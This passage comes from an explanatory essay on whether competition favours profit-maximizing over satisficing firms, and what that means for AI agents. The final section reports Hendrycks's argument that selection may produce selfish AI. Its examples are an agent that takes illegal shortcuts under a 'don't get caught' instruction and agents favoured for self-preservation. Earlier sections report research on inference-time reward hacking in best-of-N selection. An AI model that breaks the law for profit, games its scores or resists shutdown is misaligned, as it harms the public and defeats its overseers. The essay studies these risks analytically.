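The data also don't cover firms' entry and exit, where selection may be much harsher. Earlier research cited in the paper found that around half of new firms are gone within five years. The conclusion that selection is weak therefore applies only to established firms over periods of a few years.

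Bottazzi and colleagues give two possible reasons why selection among these firms is weak. The first is that firms in the same industry may hardly compete. Few buyers, for example, choose between a Fiat and a Ferrari. The second is that imperfect markets, together with widespread satisficing, allow efficient and inefficient firms to coexist without much pressure. This is a conjecture, because they studied the firms' accounts and not how managers made decisions.

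They also argue that a good deal of selection happens inside firms, when managers replace an older production process with a better one. An AI agent is more like a process than a firm in this respect. Weak competition might keep an inefficient company alive for decades, but it would not stop that company from replacing its satisficing agent next month.

### Firms that last for decades

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, studied a longer period, using data on 5,266 publicly traded American companies, excluding banks, from 1980 to 2012. The average company stayed in the data for about 14 years, and only 498 were there throughout. These survivors made up less than 10 percent of the companies but held, on average, 72 percent of the total assets. For each company and year, Mundt and colleagues calculated the return on assets, which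 is operating income divided by total assets.

Many newer companies had very poor returns, and a noticeable group still had heavy losses more than 20 years after entry. This group was much smaller among companies that lasted longer. The 498 survivors had a median return of about 9.5 percent a year, and their returns differed from that median by about 5.8 percentage points on average.

More surprisingly, the survivors were similar to one another. A typical survivor's returns over 33 years were spread much like the returns of all the survivors in any single year. If some companies were permanently better than others, each one's returns over time should instead cluster around its own level. Mundt and colleagues ran a statistical test that should reject 5 percent of companies by chance even if all of them were alike. It consistently rejected 34 of the 498, or 6.8 percent. Among shorter-lived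 companies, large and highly productive ones tended to be more profitable, but these differences faded among those that had lasted 26 years or more.

Nine survivors differed from the rest by more than chance would likely explain. Comprehensive Care, whose typical return was negative, filed for bankruptcy in 2020. St. Jude Medical consistently earned more than its peers until Abbott Laboratories, another survivor, bought it in 2017. Mundt and colleagues regard such cases as anecdotes illustrating how markets tend to eliminate firms whose returns stay unusually high or low.

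A firm can disappear without failing, as St. Jude Medical did when it was taken over. Mundt and colleagues cite research in which bankruptcy and liquidation account for only about 8 percent of corporate deaths, and transfers of ownership for the vast majority. Buyers may want a badly run company because they think they can improve it, or a well-run one for its profits.

These results are the best evidence here that competition sets a floor on profits in the long run, since very few companies stayed far below their peers for three decades. But the floor depends on what the peers earn, which may be well below what they could earn. If all 498 survivors neglected some source of profit, as most retail chains do when they set uniform prices, their returns could be just as similar. Some survivors may also have faced weak competition. Mundt and colleagues mention the economist Jan Eeckhout's argument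 that companies gained considerable market power over this period, which would have given them more room to fall short of maximum profit.

The survivors are also a selected group, so a risky strategy that ruined nine companies out of ten and enriched the other would appear among them only as a success. Mundt and colleagues therefore say that their approach cannot predict which companies will survive, or what will happen to young, small or private ones.

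The data also cannot rule out small but lasting differences between survivors. Returns fluctuate so much that a company's 33-year average would typically be off by about 1.4 percentage points through luck alone, even if each year were independent of the last. So a maximizer could have earned one point more than its satisficing rivals every year from 1980 to 2012 without standing out in the test.

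## Whether market selection favors maximizers in economic models

Company accounts cover a few decades at most, and returns fluctuate too much to reveal a small advantage for maximizers. A model can simulate any length of time, so economists have used models to test whether Friedman's argument holds in principle. Some models support it, but in others the maximizers die out.

### Survival by luck

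Alchian, who pointed out that firms need only positive profits to survive, also doubted that "maximize profit" tells a manager what to do. Suppose one project earns more on average but might lose a fortune, while another earns less but varies little. Each has a range of possible profits, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can know beforehand which will earn more. Alchian objected that picking the project with the higher average ignores the risk that makes the choice difficult.

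Risk also makes it hard to infer skill from survival. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who lost the first toss catches up. After ten years, roughly a hundred pairs would still be playing. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. Similarly, a company may have lasted a century through skill or luck, and nobody can tell which without knowing how many companies started out and what risks they took.

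Selection can still change an industry in a predictable direction. Suppose wages rise and no firm adjusts its workforce. Firms that happened to employ few workers per machine now have lower costs than the others, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm eventually uses less labor.

But selection can favor only methods that someone tries, and Alchian doubted that trial and error would lead each firm to the best one. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a pile of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the pile, because it would have to climb down first. When conditions also change, a manager can't tell whether the new method or the new conditions raised profits.

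### Satisficers that end up maximizing

*Satisficing, Selection, and the Innovating Remnant* (Winter, 1971) showed that an industry of satisficing firms can reach the same outcome as an industry of maximizers. Suppose there are three ways to make a product, which cost $10, $8 and $6 a unit. Every firm uses the $10 method, sells at $11 and is content as long as it doesn't lose money. Then one firm discovers the $6 method and expands, which pushes the price down to $9.

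Its rivals now lose money, so they search. Some find the $6 method, while others stop at the $8 method because it makes them profitable again. The firms with the $6 method keep expanding until the price falls below $8, and the rest search again. The process ends when every firm uses the $6 method and the price is $6. Almost all of the firms search only when they are losing money, yet the industry ends up with the same method and price as if they were all maximizers.

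This outcome depends on several conditions, including that someone tries the $6 method while the old one is still profitable. The "innovating remnant" in Winter's title seems to refer to those who do this. Someone could also find the method by accident. Alchian noted that firms often copy successful rivals imperfectly and sometimes stumble on something better.

Successful firms also have to expand. If the firm with the $6 method did not grow, the price would stay near $11 and its rivals would have no reason to search. Successful firms may often fail to expand, since profitable manufacturers in France and Italy did not reliably grow faster than others.

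The best method must also remain the best as it spreads. If the $6 method uses a lot of electricity, its spread may raise the price of electricity until another method becomes cheaper. The industry also needs time to adjust, so if a better method appears every few years, most firms may always be behind.

*Natural Selection, Irrationality and Monopolistic Competition* (Luo, 2009) shows that market selection can favor profit-maximizing behavior even when firms don't search for it. In Luo's model, one firm enters the industry each period and produces a randomly chosen amount that it never changes. It leaves only when its total losses exceed its total profits. Each entrant that survives takes some demand from the others, so breaking even becomes steadily harder. Eventually the only survivors are firms that have the most efficient technology, face the best market conditions and happen to produce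 the profit-maximizing amount.

This result helps reconcile Alchian with Enke, who expected only firms that optimized, or came close, to survive. A firm in Luo's model needs only to avoid losses to survive, but once enough rivals have entered, only a firm that does as well as possible can break even.

Luo's result requires a steady supply of new firms, low entry costs and firms that are tiny compared with the market. Innovative industries may not continue to meet these conditions. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*, simulated firms that compete by innovating and imitating. In their simulations, industries with rapid technological change tended to become more concentrated, although less so when firms focused on imitation.

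### Maximizers that are certain to fail

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion from Friedman. In their model, a firm that maximizes profit is certain to go bankrupt eventually, while some firms that don't maximize profit may last forever. By profit they mean the expected value of the firm's payouts, with less weight on later ones.

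The firm holds a cash reserve that rises and falls with its earnings, and it goes bankrupt if the reserve reaches zero. Let *W* be the reserve, *m* the firm's average yearly earnings and *s* the standard deviation of those earnings, a measure of how much they vary. If the firm keeps everything it earns, its chance of ever going bankrupt is:

exp(−2*mW*/*s*²)

Suppose the firm has a reserve of $10 million and earns $1 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $4 million. Its chance of ever going bankrupt is exp(−1.25), or about 29 percent. The risk is greatest early on, because the reserve tends to grow if the firm survives.

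The formula is exponential because a firm that loses $10 million must first lose $5 million and then lose another $5 million. The chance of ever losing the first $5 million is about 54 percent, and the chance of then losing the second is the same, so the chance of losing all $10 million is 0.54 times 0.54, or about 29 percent. Each further $5 million of reserve multiplies the risk by 0.54, so the risk shrinks quickly but never reaches zero.

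A profit-maximizing firm limits its reserve. An extra dollar in the reserve gives some protection against bankruptcy, but it adds less as the reserve grows, and beyond some point the owners would rather have the dollar now. Dutta and Radner prove that the most profitable policy is to pay out nothing while the reserve is below a certain ceiling, and to pay out any excess immediately.

This ceiling makes bankruptcy certain, because the firm's reserve never grows too large for a run of losses to wipe out. If the chance of such a run were at least 1 percent every year, the firm would have at most a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and a 0.004 percent chance of lasting a millennium.

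Dutta and Radner's equations make it possible to compare policies for the firm in the example, assuming an interest rate of 5 percent:

| Policy | Chance of lasting forever | Value of payments to owners |
|---|---|---|
| Pay out nothing | 71% | $0 |
| Pay out $0.5 million a year | 46% | $6.9 million |
| Pay out everything above $14.4 million | 0% | $15.5 million |

The ceiling of $14.4 million maximizes value for the owners. A firm that follows this policy lasts about 25 years on average. The firm isn't making a mistake, because it aims to maximize that value rather than to survive.

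A firm that is certain to fail can still last a very long time. If the interest rate were 1 percent, owners would lose less by waiting for their money, so the best ceiling would be about $37 million and the firm would last nearly 600 years on average. The result therefore matters most for firms with impatient owners or volatile earnings.

A firm's aim also affects which risks it takes. Suppose the firm could switch to a safer project that earns only $0.8 million a year on average, with a standard deviation of $2 million. If it kept all its earnings, its chance of bankruptcy would fall from 29 percent to about 2 percent. A firm that cared only about survival would choose the safer project. Dutta and Radner show that a profit maximizer chooses this cautiously only when its reserve is close to zero. When its reserve is at the ceiling, it takes the project with the highest average earnings, even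 if it is very risky.

Whether selection favors maximizers depends heavily on how profit is defined. If profit meant earnings rather than payments to owners, a firm could maximize it by never paying anything out, which would also give the firm its best chance of survival. Dutta and Radner reject this definition because investors would never get any money back. Nelson and Winter counted earnings as profit, and Dutta and Radner think a fully rational version of Nelson and Winter's model would have to favor maximizers.

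### Whether anyone would fund the survivors

Friedman might reply that investors would refuse to fund a firm that doesn't maximize profit. Dutta and Radner answer that the most productive firms can satisfy investors without earning as much as possible. The firm in the example can make payments worth $15.5 million. If investors would accept payments worth $12 million, the founder has $3.5 million to spare. A profit-maximizing founder would take it as income, but another founder could leave it in the firm as extra reserve. The reserve gives the firm a chance of lasting forever, and the investors still get everything they were promised. Only the least productive firms that can still attract funding have to maximize.

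Even so, the survivors would take a long time to become a majority. Suppose ten maximizing firms start each year and last 25 years on average, while one firm that will last forever also starts each year. There would be about 250 maximizers at any time, so the firms that last forever would match their number after 250 years and outnumber them ten to one after 2,500 years.

A majority of firms might also hold only a small part of the wealth. Dutta and Radner mention a 1992 model by Dutta and Rangarajan Sundaram in which firms that aim to survive become the most common, while the few remaining profit maximizers come to hold most of the money.

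A firm's policy can survive its bankruptcy. Owners who have collected 25 years of payments can use them to start another firm run the same way, so maximizing could remain common even though no maximizing firm lasts. AI agents are closer to this case, since a design can spread to new users after an earlier user has gone bankrupt.

Dutta and Radner also acknowledge that a maximizing firm could survive if it could cheaply raise new money every time it ran out. Their model leaves out takeovers, which might threaten a firm with an unusually large reserve. They also accept that Friedman's argument holds if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund anyone who doesn't maximize. Successful AI agents come much closer to meeting this condition than successful factories do.

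### Winning by harming rivals

Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, found another way for maximizers to lose, which he called spite. A firm with market power may be able to reduce its rivals' profits by more than it reduces its own. Doing so makes it less likely to survive than if it had maximized, but more likely to survive than its rivals.

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and its price in dollars is 12 minus their total output. If each makes 4 units, the price is $4 and each earns $16. Neither can earn more by changing its output alone. But if one raises its output to 6 units, the price falls to $2. That firm's profit falls by $4, to $12, while its rival's falls by $8, to $8.

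| First firm's output | Rival's output | Price | First firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $4 | $16 | $16 |
| 6 | 4 | $2 | $12 | $8 |
| 6 | 3 | $3 | $18 | $9 |
| 6 | 6 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Both firms sell at the same price, so whichever produces more earns more, as long as the price is above zero. If the rival keeps maximizing its own profit, it responds to the spiteful firm's 6 units by cutting its output to 3. The spiteful firm then earns $18, more than it did before. But if both firms try to get ahead this way, each ends up producing 6 units and earning nothing.

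Spite does not work in a market with many tiny firms. A wheat farmer who grows more wheat barely affects the price other farmers receive. Luo and Schaffer can both be right, because Luo models firms this small, while Schaffer models firms large enough to harm one another.

### When capital markets help

Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way to run a firm might change with market conditions. Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, studied what happens when prices respond to the growth of firms. They began with firms that cannot raise outside money and so can grow only by reinvesting. In this model, a maximizer drives out a firm that has the same technology but repeatedly does worse, provided their owners are equally patient.

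Patience matters because it determines how much the owners reinvest. Suppose a maximizing firm turns each dollar into $1.10 and its owners reinvest 90 percent of the revenue. Its capital shrinks by 1 percent per period. If a satisficing firm turns each dollar into only $1.08 but its owners reinvest 95 percent, its capital grows by 2.6 percent. The satisficer will eventually dominate even though it is less profitable.

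A firm that is the only producer of something can also survive with poor methods. If it began to disappear, its product would become scarce, and the price would rise until the firm was profitable again.

Efficient firms can even disappear. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, four firms use the same input to make two goods that people want in nearly fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The two efficient firms each specialize in one of the goods. When one grows too large, the price of its product collapses and it loses money, and then the other becomes too large. The two inefficient firms make a somewhat more even mix of the goods, which probably makes their income steadier.

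If people demand the right proportions strongly enough, both specialists disappear and only the inefficient firms remain. An efficient newcomer may not reverse this, since in simulations a specialist that entered the market with a third of the capital lost it all. But if the two specialists merged, they could coordinate their output and drive out the inefficient firms.

A capital market can solve this problem if all investors predict prices and returns correctly. They then fund only the most profitable firms, so inefficient ones never operate. Blume and Easley regard this as weak support for Friedman, because the investors choose correctly from the start and no selection takes place.

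If some investors make mistakes, selection must work by reducing their wealth, and it may fail. In another example, one investor always puts 87.5 percent of their savings into an efficient technology and the rest into an inefficient one. A second investor expects the prices that would prevail if everyone were rational, but the first investor's mistakes make that forecast wrong. The second investor takes over only if they start with about 99.94 percent of the wealth. Otherwise, the first retains enough wealth to keep funding the inefficient technology.

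The example assumes a particular way of dividing the second investor's money, and other assumptions can lead to the opposite result. Selection also works better if the second investor can predict exactly how other people's mistakes will affect prices. Blume and Easley show that such an investor can drive out one who funds only non-maximizing firms, but they consider this much foresight unrealistic.

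### When a satisficer does well

The claim that competition will eliminate satisficing AI could mean that satisficers grow more slowly, that they fail more often, or that they earn less than their direct rivals. In these models, a firm can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

Growth determines the outcome in Blume and Easley's model without a capital market, and it drives the spread of better methods in Winter's. A satisficer can keep up if it searches whenever it falls behind, or if its owners reinvest more than a maximizer's owners do. It can also outgrow a maximizer that pursues the highest average return. For example, if a risky project is equally likely to multiply a firm's capital by 2.5 or by 0.2 each period, it gains 35 percent on average, so this maximizer puts all its capital into it. But one good period and one bad period cut that capital in half. After ten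 of each, the maximizer has less than a thousandth of what it started with. A satisficer that accepted a safe 5 percent per period would have about 2.7 times its original capital over the same 20 periods.

Blume and Easley conjecture that under uncertainty, selection favors firms with the highest average *logarithm* of revenue, which measures long-run growth. A firm that maximized this would also refuse the risky project. The satisficer in the example wins because its rival chose a poor objective to maximize, so the example doesn't show that satisficing is generally better than maximizing.

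Survival decides the outcome in both Dutta and Radner's model and Luo's, but the two models have different implications for satisficers. In Dutta and Radner's model, a firm that aims to pay its owners $0.5 million a year and saves any surplus has a 46 percent chance of lasting forever. If it aimed to pay them $1.2 million, it would be certain to fail, because it earns only $1 million on average. Its advantage comes from having a modest target rather than from satisficing as such. In Luo's model, a modest target doesn't help once the market is crowded, because a satisficer can then survive only if it happens to produce the profit-maximizing amount.

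Selection in Schaffer's model depends on relative profit, so restraint is usually a disadvantage. If a satisficer in the two-firm market stops at 3 units, a maximizing rival will make 4.5 and earn $20.25, while the satisficer earns $13.50. Schaffer's result is therefore a problem for Friedman, but it offers little reassurance to those who want restrained AI, because the firm that beats the maximizer is even more aggressive.

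Satisficers can do better if they compare themselves with firms in other markets. Dixon (2000) models an economy of many markets, each with a few firms, in which every firm has to keep up with the economy's average profit. In this model, strong long-run pressures push the firms in each market toward collusion.

In the two-firm example, if both firms make only 3 units, the price is $6 and each earns $18, the most that both can earn at once. The average across similar markets can't exceed $18, so neither firm has a reason to change. As more pairs settle on 3 units, the average rises above $16, and pairs that make 4 units each become dissatisfied and try something else. A maximizer wouldn't stay at 3 units, because it could earn more by raising its output to 4.5. Satisficers can therefore earn more than maximizers would in the same market, while their customers pay $6 a unit instead of $4.

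## Whether the reasons firms satisfice apply to AI agents

Firms satisfice for several reasons, only some of which apply to AI agents. Managers settle for a good-enough option because assessing more options takes time, they have too little data to tell which is best, their colleagues want different things, or they would rather not work harder. Badly run firms also survive longer when competitors are slow to copy better ones. The field studies of managers are evidence about AI only to the extent that these reasons apply to AI agents.

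### The cost of searching

Suppose an agent looks at options one at a time. Each option is equally likely to be worth anything between 0 and 1, and each look costs *c* in the same units. If the best option so far is worth *z*, another look finds something better with probability 1 − *z*, and the average improvement is then (1 − *z*)/2. So another look is worth (1 − *z*)²/2 on average. The agent should keep looking while this exceeds *c*, which puts the best threshold where the two are equal:

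(1 − *z*)²/2 = *c*, so *z* = 1 − √(2*c*)

*Applications. Markov Models*, a textbook chapter on optimal stopping, proves that this rule is optimal whether or not the agent can go back to earlier options. The rule applies when *c*, the cost of each look, is at most 0.5. If *c* is higher, the agent should take the first option. Since a fraction 1 − *z* of the options meet the threshold, the agent needs 1/(1 − *z*) looks on average.

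| Cost per look | Threshold | Average looks | Average value found | Total cost of looking | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.000002 | 0.998 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

Cheap computation therefore moves an agent of this kind closer to maximizing but never makes it a full maximizer, because its threshold stays below 1 as long as examining an option costs anything.

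The loss from an outdated threshold also shrinks. An agent that kept its threshold at 0.8 after the cost fell to 0.0002 would net about 0.90 instead of 0.98, a loss of 8 percent. An agent that kept a threshold of 0.98 after the next fall in cost would lose less than 1 percent, which a buyer might never notice.

This happens only because no option is worth more than 1. Suppose instead that the values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so very high values are rare but there is no upper limit. The best threshold is then ln(1/*c*), and the agent needs 1/*c* looks on average. When the cost falls from 0.02 to 0.0002, the threshold rises from 3.9 to 8.5 and the number of looks from 50 to 5,000. An agent that kept the old threshold would get little more than half of what it could get with the new one. A search for new drugs may resemble this case, but a search for office supplies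 probably doesn't.

Some options also take a long time to check, however cheap computing becomes. A supplier may take a day to send a quote, and a laboratory test may take weeks. Some problems, such as chess, are too large for any computer to search completely. Artinger and colleagues put the number of possible chess games at about 10¹²⁰, more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe.

When options expire, an agent needs a stopping rule even if searching uses no resources. Suppose it sees a known number of candidates in random order, can only rank them against one another, and can't return to one it has rejected. To have the best chance of picking the top candidate, it should reject about the first 37 percent and then take the first one that is better than all of those.

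### Too little data

Artinger and colleagues argue that the time and effort saved on search can't fully explain why satisficing works, because simple rules sometimes predict better than complex models even when those savings are ignored. For example, marketing managers often assume that a customer who has bought nothing for a certain number of days won't come back. In 2008, Wübben and von Wangenheim found that this rule predicted purchases at least as well as a sophisticated statistical model, using data from three industries and testing on cases that hadn't been used to fit either one. They had set out to show that the model would predict better.

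The usual explanation divides the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far off a method's predictions would be on average across all the data samples it might have learned from. Variance is how much the predictions change from one sample to the next, and noise is the part of the error that nobody could predict. A simple rule often has more bias than a complex model but less variance.

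Suppose a retail chain wants to forecast weekly sales of a product in one store. The store's true average is 104 units, the average for the whole chain is 100, and sales in the store vary from week to week with a standard deviation of 20. If the chain forecasts 100 for every store, its forecast for this one has a bias of 4 and almost no variance. If it uses the store's own past sales, the forecast has no bias, but its variance is 400 divided by the number of weeks of data. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both methods, the errors are:

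| Weeks of data | Forecast of 100 for every store | Average of the store's own sales |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 100 |
| 25 | 16 | 16 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 |

The cruder forecast is better until the chain has 25 weeks of data. A faster computer would make no difference, because the problem is having only four numbers to average. This reason for using simple rules therefore still applies when computation is cheaper.

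Artinger and colleagues cite a comparison across 63 datasets in which simple rules did well with limited data but lost their advantage as the amount grew. Optimizing models can need a great deal of data to do better, though. Dividing money equally among stocks is a simple rule, though not a satisficing one because it has no aspiration level. With 25 stocks, a standard optimizing model would need about 250 years of prices to beat it, and with 50 stocks it would need about 500.

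Better models also weaken the case for biased methods. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) points out that a biased method is useful only relative to the alternatives, and that a model with the same low variance and less bias would generally be preferable. A large AI model might be such an alternative, because it has learned from many other cases before it sees the first week of a store's sales. Larger models don't always have more variance, either. *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well* (2024) shows that making a common prediction method more flexible can reduce both bias and variance on new cases.

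But even unlimited data about the past may not help if conditions change. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, compare models that simply add up the effects of different factors with flexible ones that also learn how the factors interact. Suppose a flexible model learns in one city that hot weekends bring 10 extra sales, beyond the separate effects of heat and weekends. If the true figure in the next city is 4, the flexible model is off by 6, while a model that ignores the pattern is off by 4. In a case like this, the pattern is worth using only if it keeps more than half its strength. Ignoring interactions doesn't protect a simple model from changes in the separate effects.

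More reasoning can also make an AI's answers worse. Bogdan (2026), in *Free Energy Heuristics*, varied how long seven language models reasoned before answering. On questions with deep uncertainty, such as forecasts of one-off events and ethical dilemmas, longer reasoning lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 percentage points. It did not have this effect on control questions with definite answers. For the two most advanced models, the result was in the same direction but inconclusive. The finding also depends on how one grades answers to questions that have no settled answer.

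This evidence doesn't favor an agent that settles for worse predictions. A maximizer that tested its methods on new data would also adopt the marketing managers' rule, because the rule predicts well. Uncertainty gives AI agents a lasting reason to use simple rules, but it doesn't give them a reason to stop looking for better ones.

### When scores are noisy

The more options an agent searches, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gives an example with three options that are all worth zero, where each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average. The average overestimate rises to about 2 with 30 options and about 3.2 with 1,000.

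When a chosen option turns out worse than estimated, that isn't necessarily a reason to search less. If the estimation errors are equally large for every option, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice. A long search is riskier when unusual options have larger errors, because it turns up more of those options.

Language models provide a direct test. In best-of-*N*, a model writes *N* answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) tested this with a small language model and up to 512 answers per question. On grade-school math problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at 512 answers. On varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the scores are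 imperfect, best-of-*N* can get worse in this way once *N* is large enough.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that as selection gets stronger, true quality may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall at first and then rise.

A maximizer can avoid much of the damage by using a more cautious score. When Yu and colleagues lowered the scores of answers that looked unlike the model's typical ones, accuracy on the math problems was 81.1 percent with 512 answers, close to its peak of 82.6 percent, but accuracy on the reasoning problems still fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent.

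Another remedy is much closer to satisficing. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-*N* performs as well as possible if the developer chooses *N* well, and proposes a variant that doesn't get worse as *N* grows. In its ideal form, the variant picks at random from the model's usual answers that score above a threshold, which is equivalent to a satisficer generating answers one by one and returning the first acceptable one.

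Satisficing could give a principal better results here, but the principal has to check the answers rather than only their scores. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that 512 answers were better than ten. Even careful testing may not be enough. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which a slightly wrong model is accurate on average and passes tests on separate data. The option it rates highest appears about as good as the true best option but is worth nothing.

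### Conflicting goals and the easy life

In Cyert and March's account, managers set a separate target for each goal because the sales, production and finance departments wanted different things. A single AI agent has no departments, so if its principal can give it one objective, the agent can pursue that objective without bargaining with anyone.

Many principals can't do this. If a company lets an AI agent buy its parts, the finance department will still want low prices, the factory will want reliable delivery and the lawyers will want suppliers that comply with the law. The easiest way to satisfy them all is probably to set a minimum standard for each. Sometimes, too, doing well on one goal can't make up for doing badly on another. Artinger and colleagues describe a procedure developed for the Bank of England that classifies a bank as vulnerable if its leverage ratio, roughly its capital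 relative to its assets, is below 4.1 percent, however good its other figures are.

Conflict among goals is therefore a feature of human organizations that also appears when many people and rules govern an AI. But minimum standards alone don't make an agent a satisficer. The buying agent could apply all three standards and still compare every supplier that meets them to find the cheapest. It satisfices only if someone also tells it to stop at the first supplier that meets them.

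Managers may also accept lower profit because they would have to do the extra work while the owners would get most of the gain. This reason applies mostly to humans, since an AI agent doesn't lose free time when it works harder. If training has made an agent do too little, its owner can retrain it or switch to another.

The people who work with the agent still have limited time, however. If it finds a slightly cheaper supplier every week and a manager has to arrange each change, the manager may tell it to report only savings above $10,000. This threshold lasts only as long as the company needs the manager to make the changes, and Gwern's argument about the cost of human review suggests that the company will try to remove that need.

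### Copying firms and copying agents

*From Firms to Computation* compares a firm's routines to genes, because they store what the firm has learned and other firms can inherit them. But a routine usually depends on the habits of many people, so a rival that copies it has to reconstruct it from the outside or hire some of those people. An AI agent is much easier to copy:

| | A firm's method | An AI agent |
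|---|---|---|
| What a rival has to copy | Habits and knowledge spread among many people | A model, its instructions and its tools |
| Accuracy | Partial, with accidental changes | Exact, if the rival can get the files or buy access |
| Time needed | Often months or years | Often minutes or days |
| What the copy lacks | The original staff and their local knowledge | The original user's data and customers |

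Exact copying can make selection stronger. The breeder's equation, which comes from animal and plant breeding, describes how:

*R* = *h*²*S*

*S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the average, *h*² is the share of that advantage that their offspring inherit, and *R* is the improvement in the next generation. Suppose the best firm in an industry scores 10 points above the average. If its imitators reproduce 30 percent of that advantage, they improve by 3 points. Exact copies of an AI agent with the same lead might seem to gain all 10.

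It does so only if the 10 points reflect a real advantage, because a lucky score does not carry over to copies of the agent. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and kept a new version whenever it scored better on a small test. They estimated that on a 16-question test, the best version's real advantage over the average version was only 1 to 51 percent of its measured advantage. After repeated selection, the final version's test score exceeded its accuracy on new questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

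Selection among AI agents should therefore be strongest for qualities that companies can measure often. An agent that answers 10,000 customers a week gives its owner plenty of evidence about its ordinary performance but very little about an error that occurs once in a million conversations.

*From Firms to Computation* also separates selection between firms from selection inside them, using the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which average performance rises to the extent that better performers spread more than worse ones. The paper's version has separate terms for competition between firms, competition among the people in a firm, competition among its AI agents, and interactions between people and AI.

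Selection inside a firm can be strong even where selection between firms is weak, as it seemed to be among the French and Italian manufacturers. For example, one of those manufacturers might run 100 AI agents and replace the worst 50 each week with copies of the best 50.

Copying also removes the variation that selection depends on. Once all 100 agents are copies of the same one, replacing some with others changes nothing until somebody introduces a new version. A company can do that in minutes by changing an agent's instructions, but companies that buy from the same few developers may still end up with very similar agents.

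Identical agents can also fail together. Suppose 100 firms use different agents, and each firm has a 1 percent chance per year of a ruinous failure. About one firm fails each year, and the others can learn from it. If all 100 use the same agent, and a single hidden flaw has a 1 percent chance per year of ruining them all, the average is still one failure per year. But the firms will probably see no failures for decades and then all fail at once. Until then, the agent could outperform safer designs without any sign of the flaw.

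### Saving costs and limiting harm

When satisficing saves search costs, the agent's owner benefits. In the first example, where each look cost 0.02, an owner who set a threshold of 0.98 would spend 1.00 on average to find an option worth 0.99. Competition would therefore favor owners who set a lower threshold, even if nobody is thinking about safety.

A threshold meant as a safety limit may benefit mainly other people. Suppose the cost of a look falls to 0.0002, but the owner keeps the threshold at 0.8 because pushing harder on a flawed proxy could do serious harm. Keeping the limit costs the owner about 0.08 per task. If it prevents harm worth 1,000 once in every 5,000 tasks, it saves an average of 0.2 per task, more than twice its cost. But if other people would bear nine-tenths of the harm, the owner saves only 0.02 per task and would earn more without the limit.

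Even an owner who would bear all the harm might remove the limit by mistake. The owner would see the saving of 0.08 immediately, but there is an 82 percent chance that the first 1,000 tasks without the limit would cause no harm.

Satisficing that saves costs is therefore profitable on its own, but a safety limit is profitable only if the owner bears enough of the harm and takes rare events into account. As computing gets cheaper, the most profitable threshold rises above the safety limit. When each look cost 0.02, the most profitable threshold was 0.8, the same as the safety limit, so the limit did not reduce the owner's net result. At 0.0002 per look, the most profitable threshold is 0.98, and keeping the limit at 0.8 reduces the net result by 8 percent. Managers who stopped early to save themselves effort never had to accept such a loss, so their example is poor evidence that the owners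 of AI agents would.

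## What happens when AI agents are put under selection

A company that copies its most profitable agents and drops the rest is selecting among them, and over many rounds the agents may change in ways nobody planned. Hendrycks expects them to become selfish. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses "selfish" for traits that expand an AI's influence at the expense of humans, which an AI can have without feelings or even intentions.

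Hendrycks argues that competition may weaken safety measures so much that natural selection largely decides which AIs survive, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior. The most influential AIs would then be selfish even if some developers built altruistic ones, because less altruistic rivals would outcompete them.

One of his examples is a company that replaces the instruction "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Suppose an ordinary task earns $10, and one task in a hundred offers an illegal shortcut worth an extra $50. An agent with the looser instruction earns $10.50 per task on average. Its owner sees a 5 percent advantage and may copy the agent without knowing where the extra money comes from.

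Selection could also favor self-preservation, since an agent can't pursue its goals after someone switches it off. Software can pass through generations much faster than animals. Hendrycks imagines millions of AI generations within a human lifetime.

Natural selection might favor both selfishness and maximizing, though they are different traits. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), organisms that had to compete for resources evolved a drive to acquire as much as possible and keep rivals from consuming the same resources. This is a little too strong, since most animals stop eating when they are full. Even undirected evolution can produce something like an aspiration level when more of a resource would do little good.

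### Breeding and blind selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI development can meet the three conditions for natural selection but deny that this predicts selfishness. Dog breeding meets the conditions too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and breeders decide which dogs have puppies. Many breeds became meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from reproducing. Other breeds became vicious because their breeders wanted fighting dogs.

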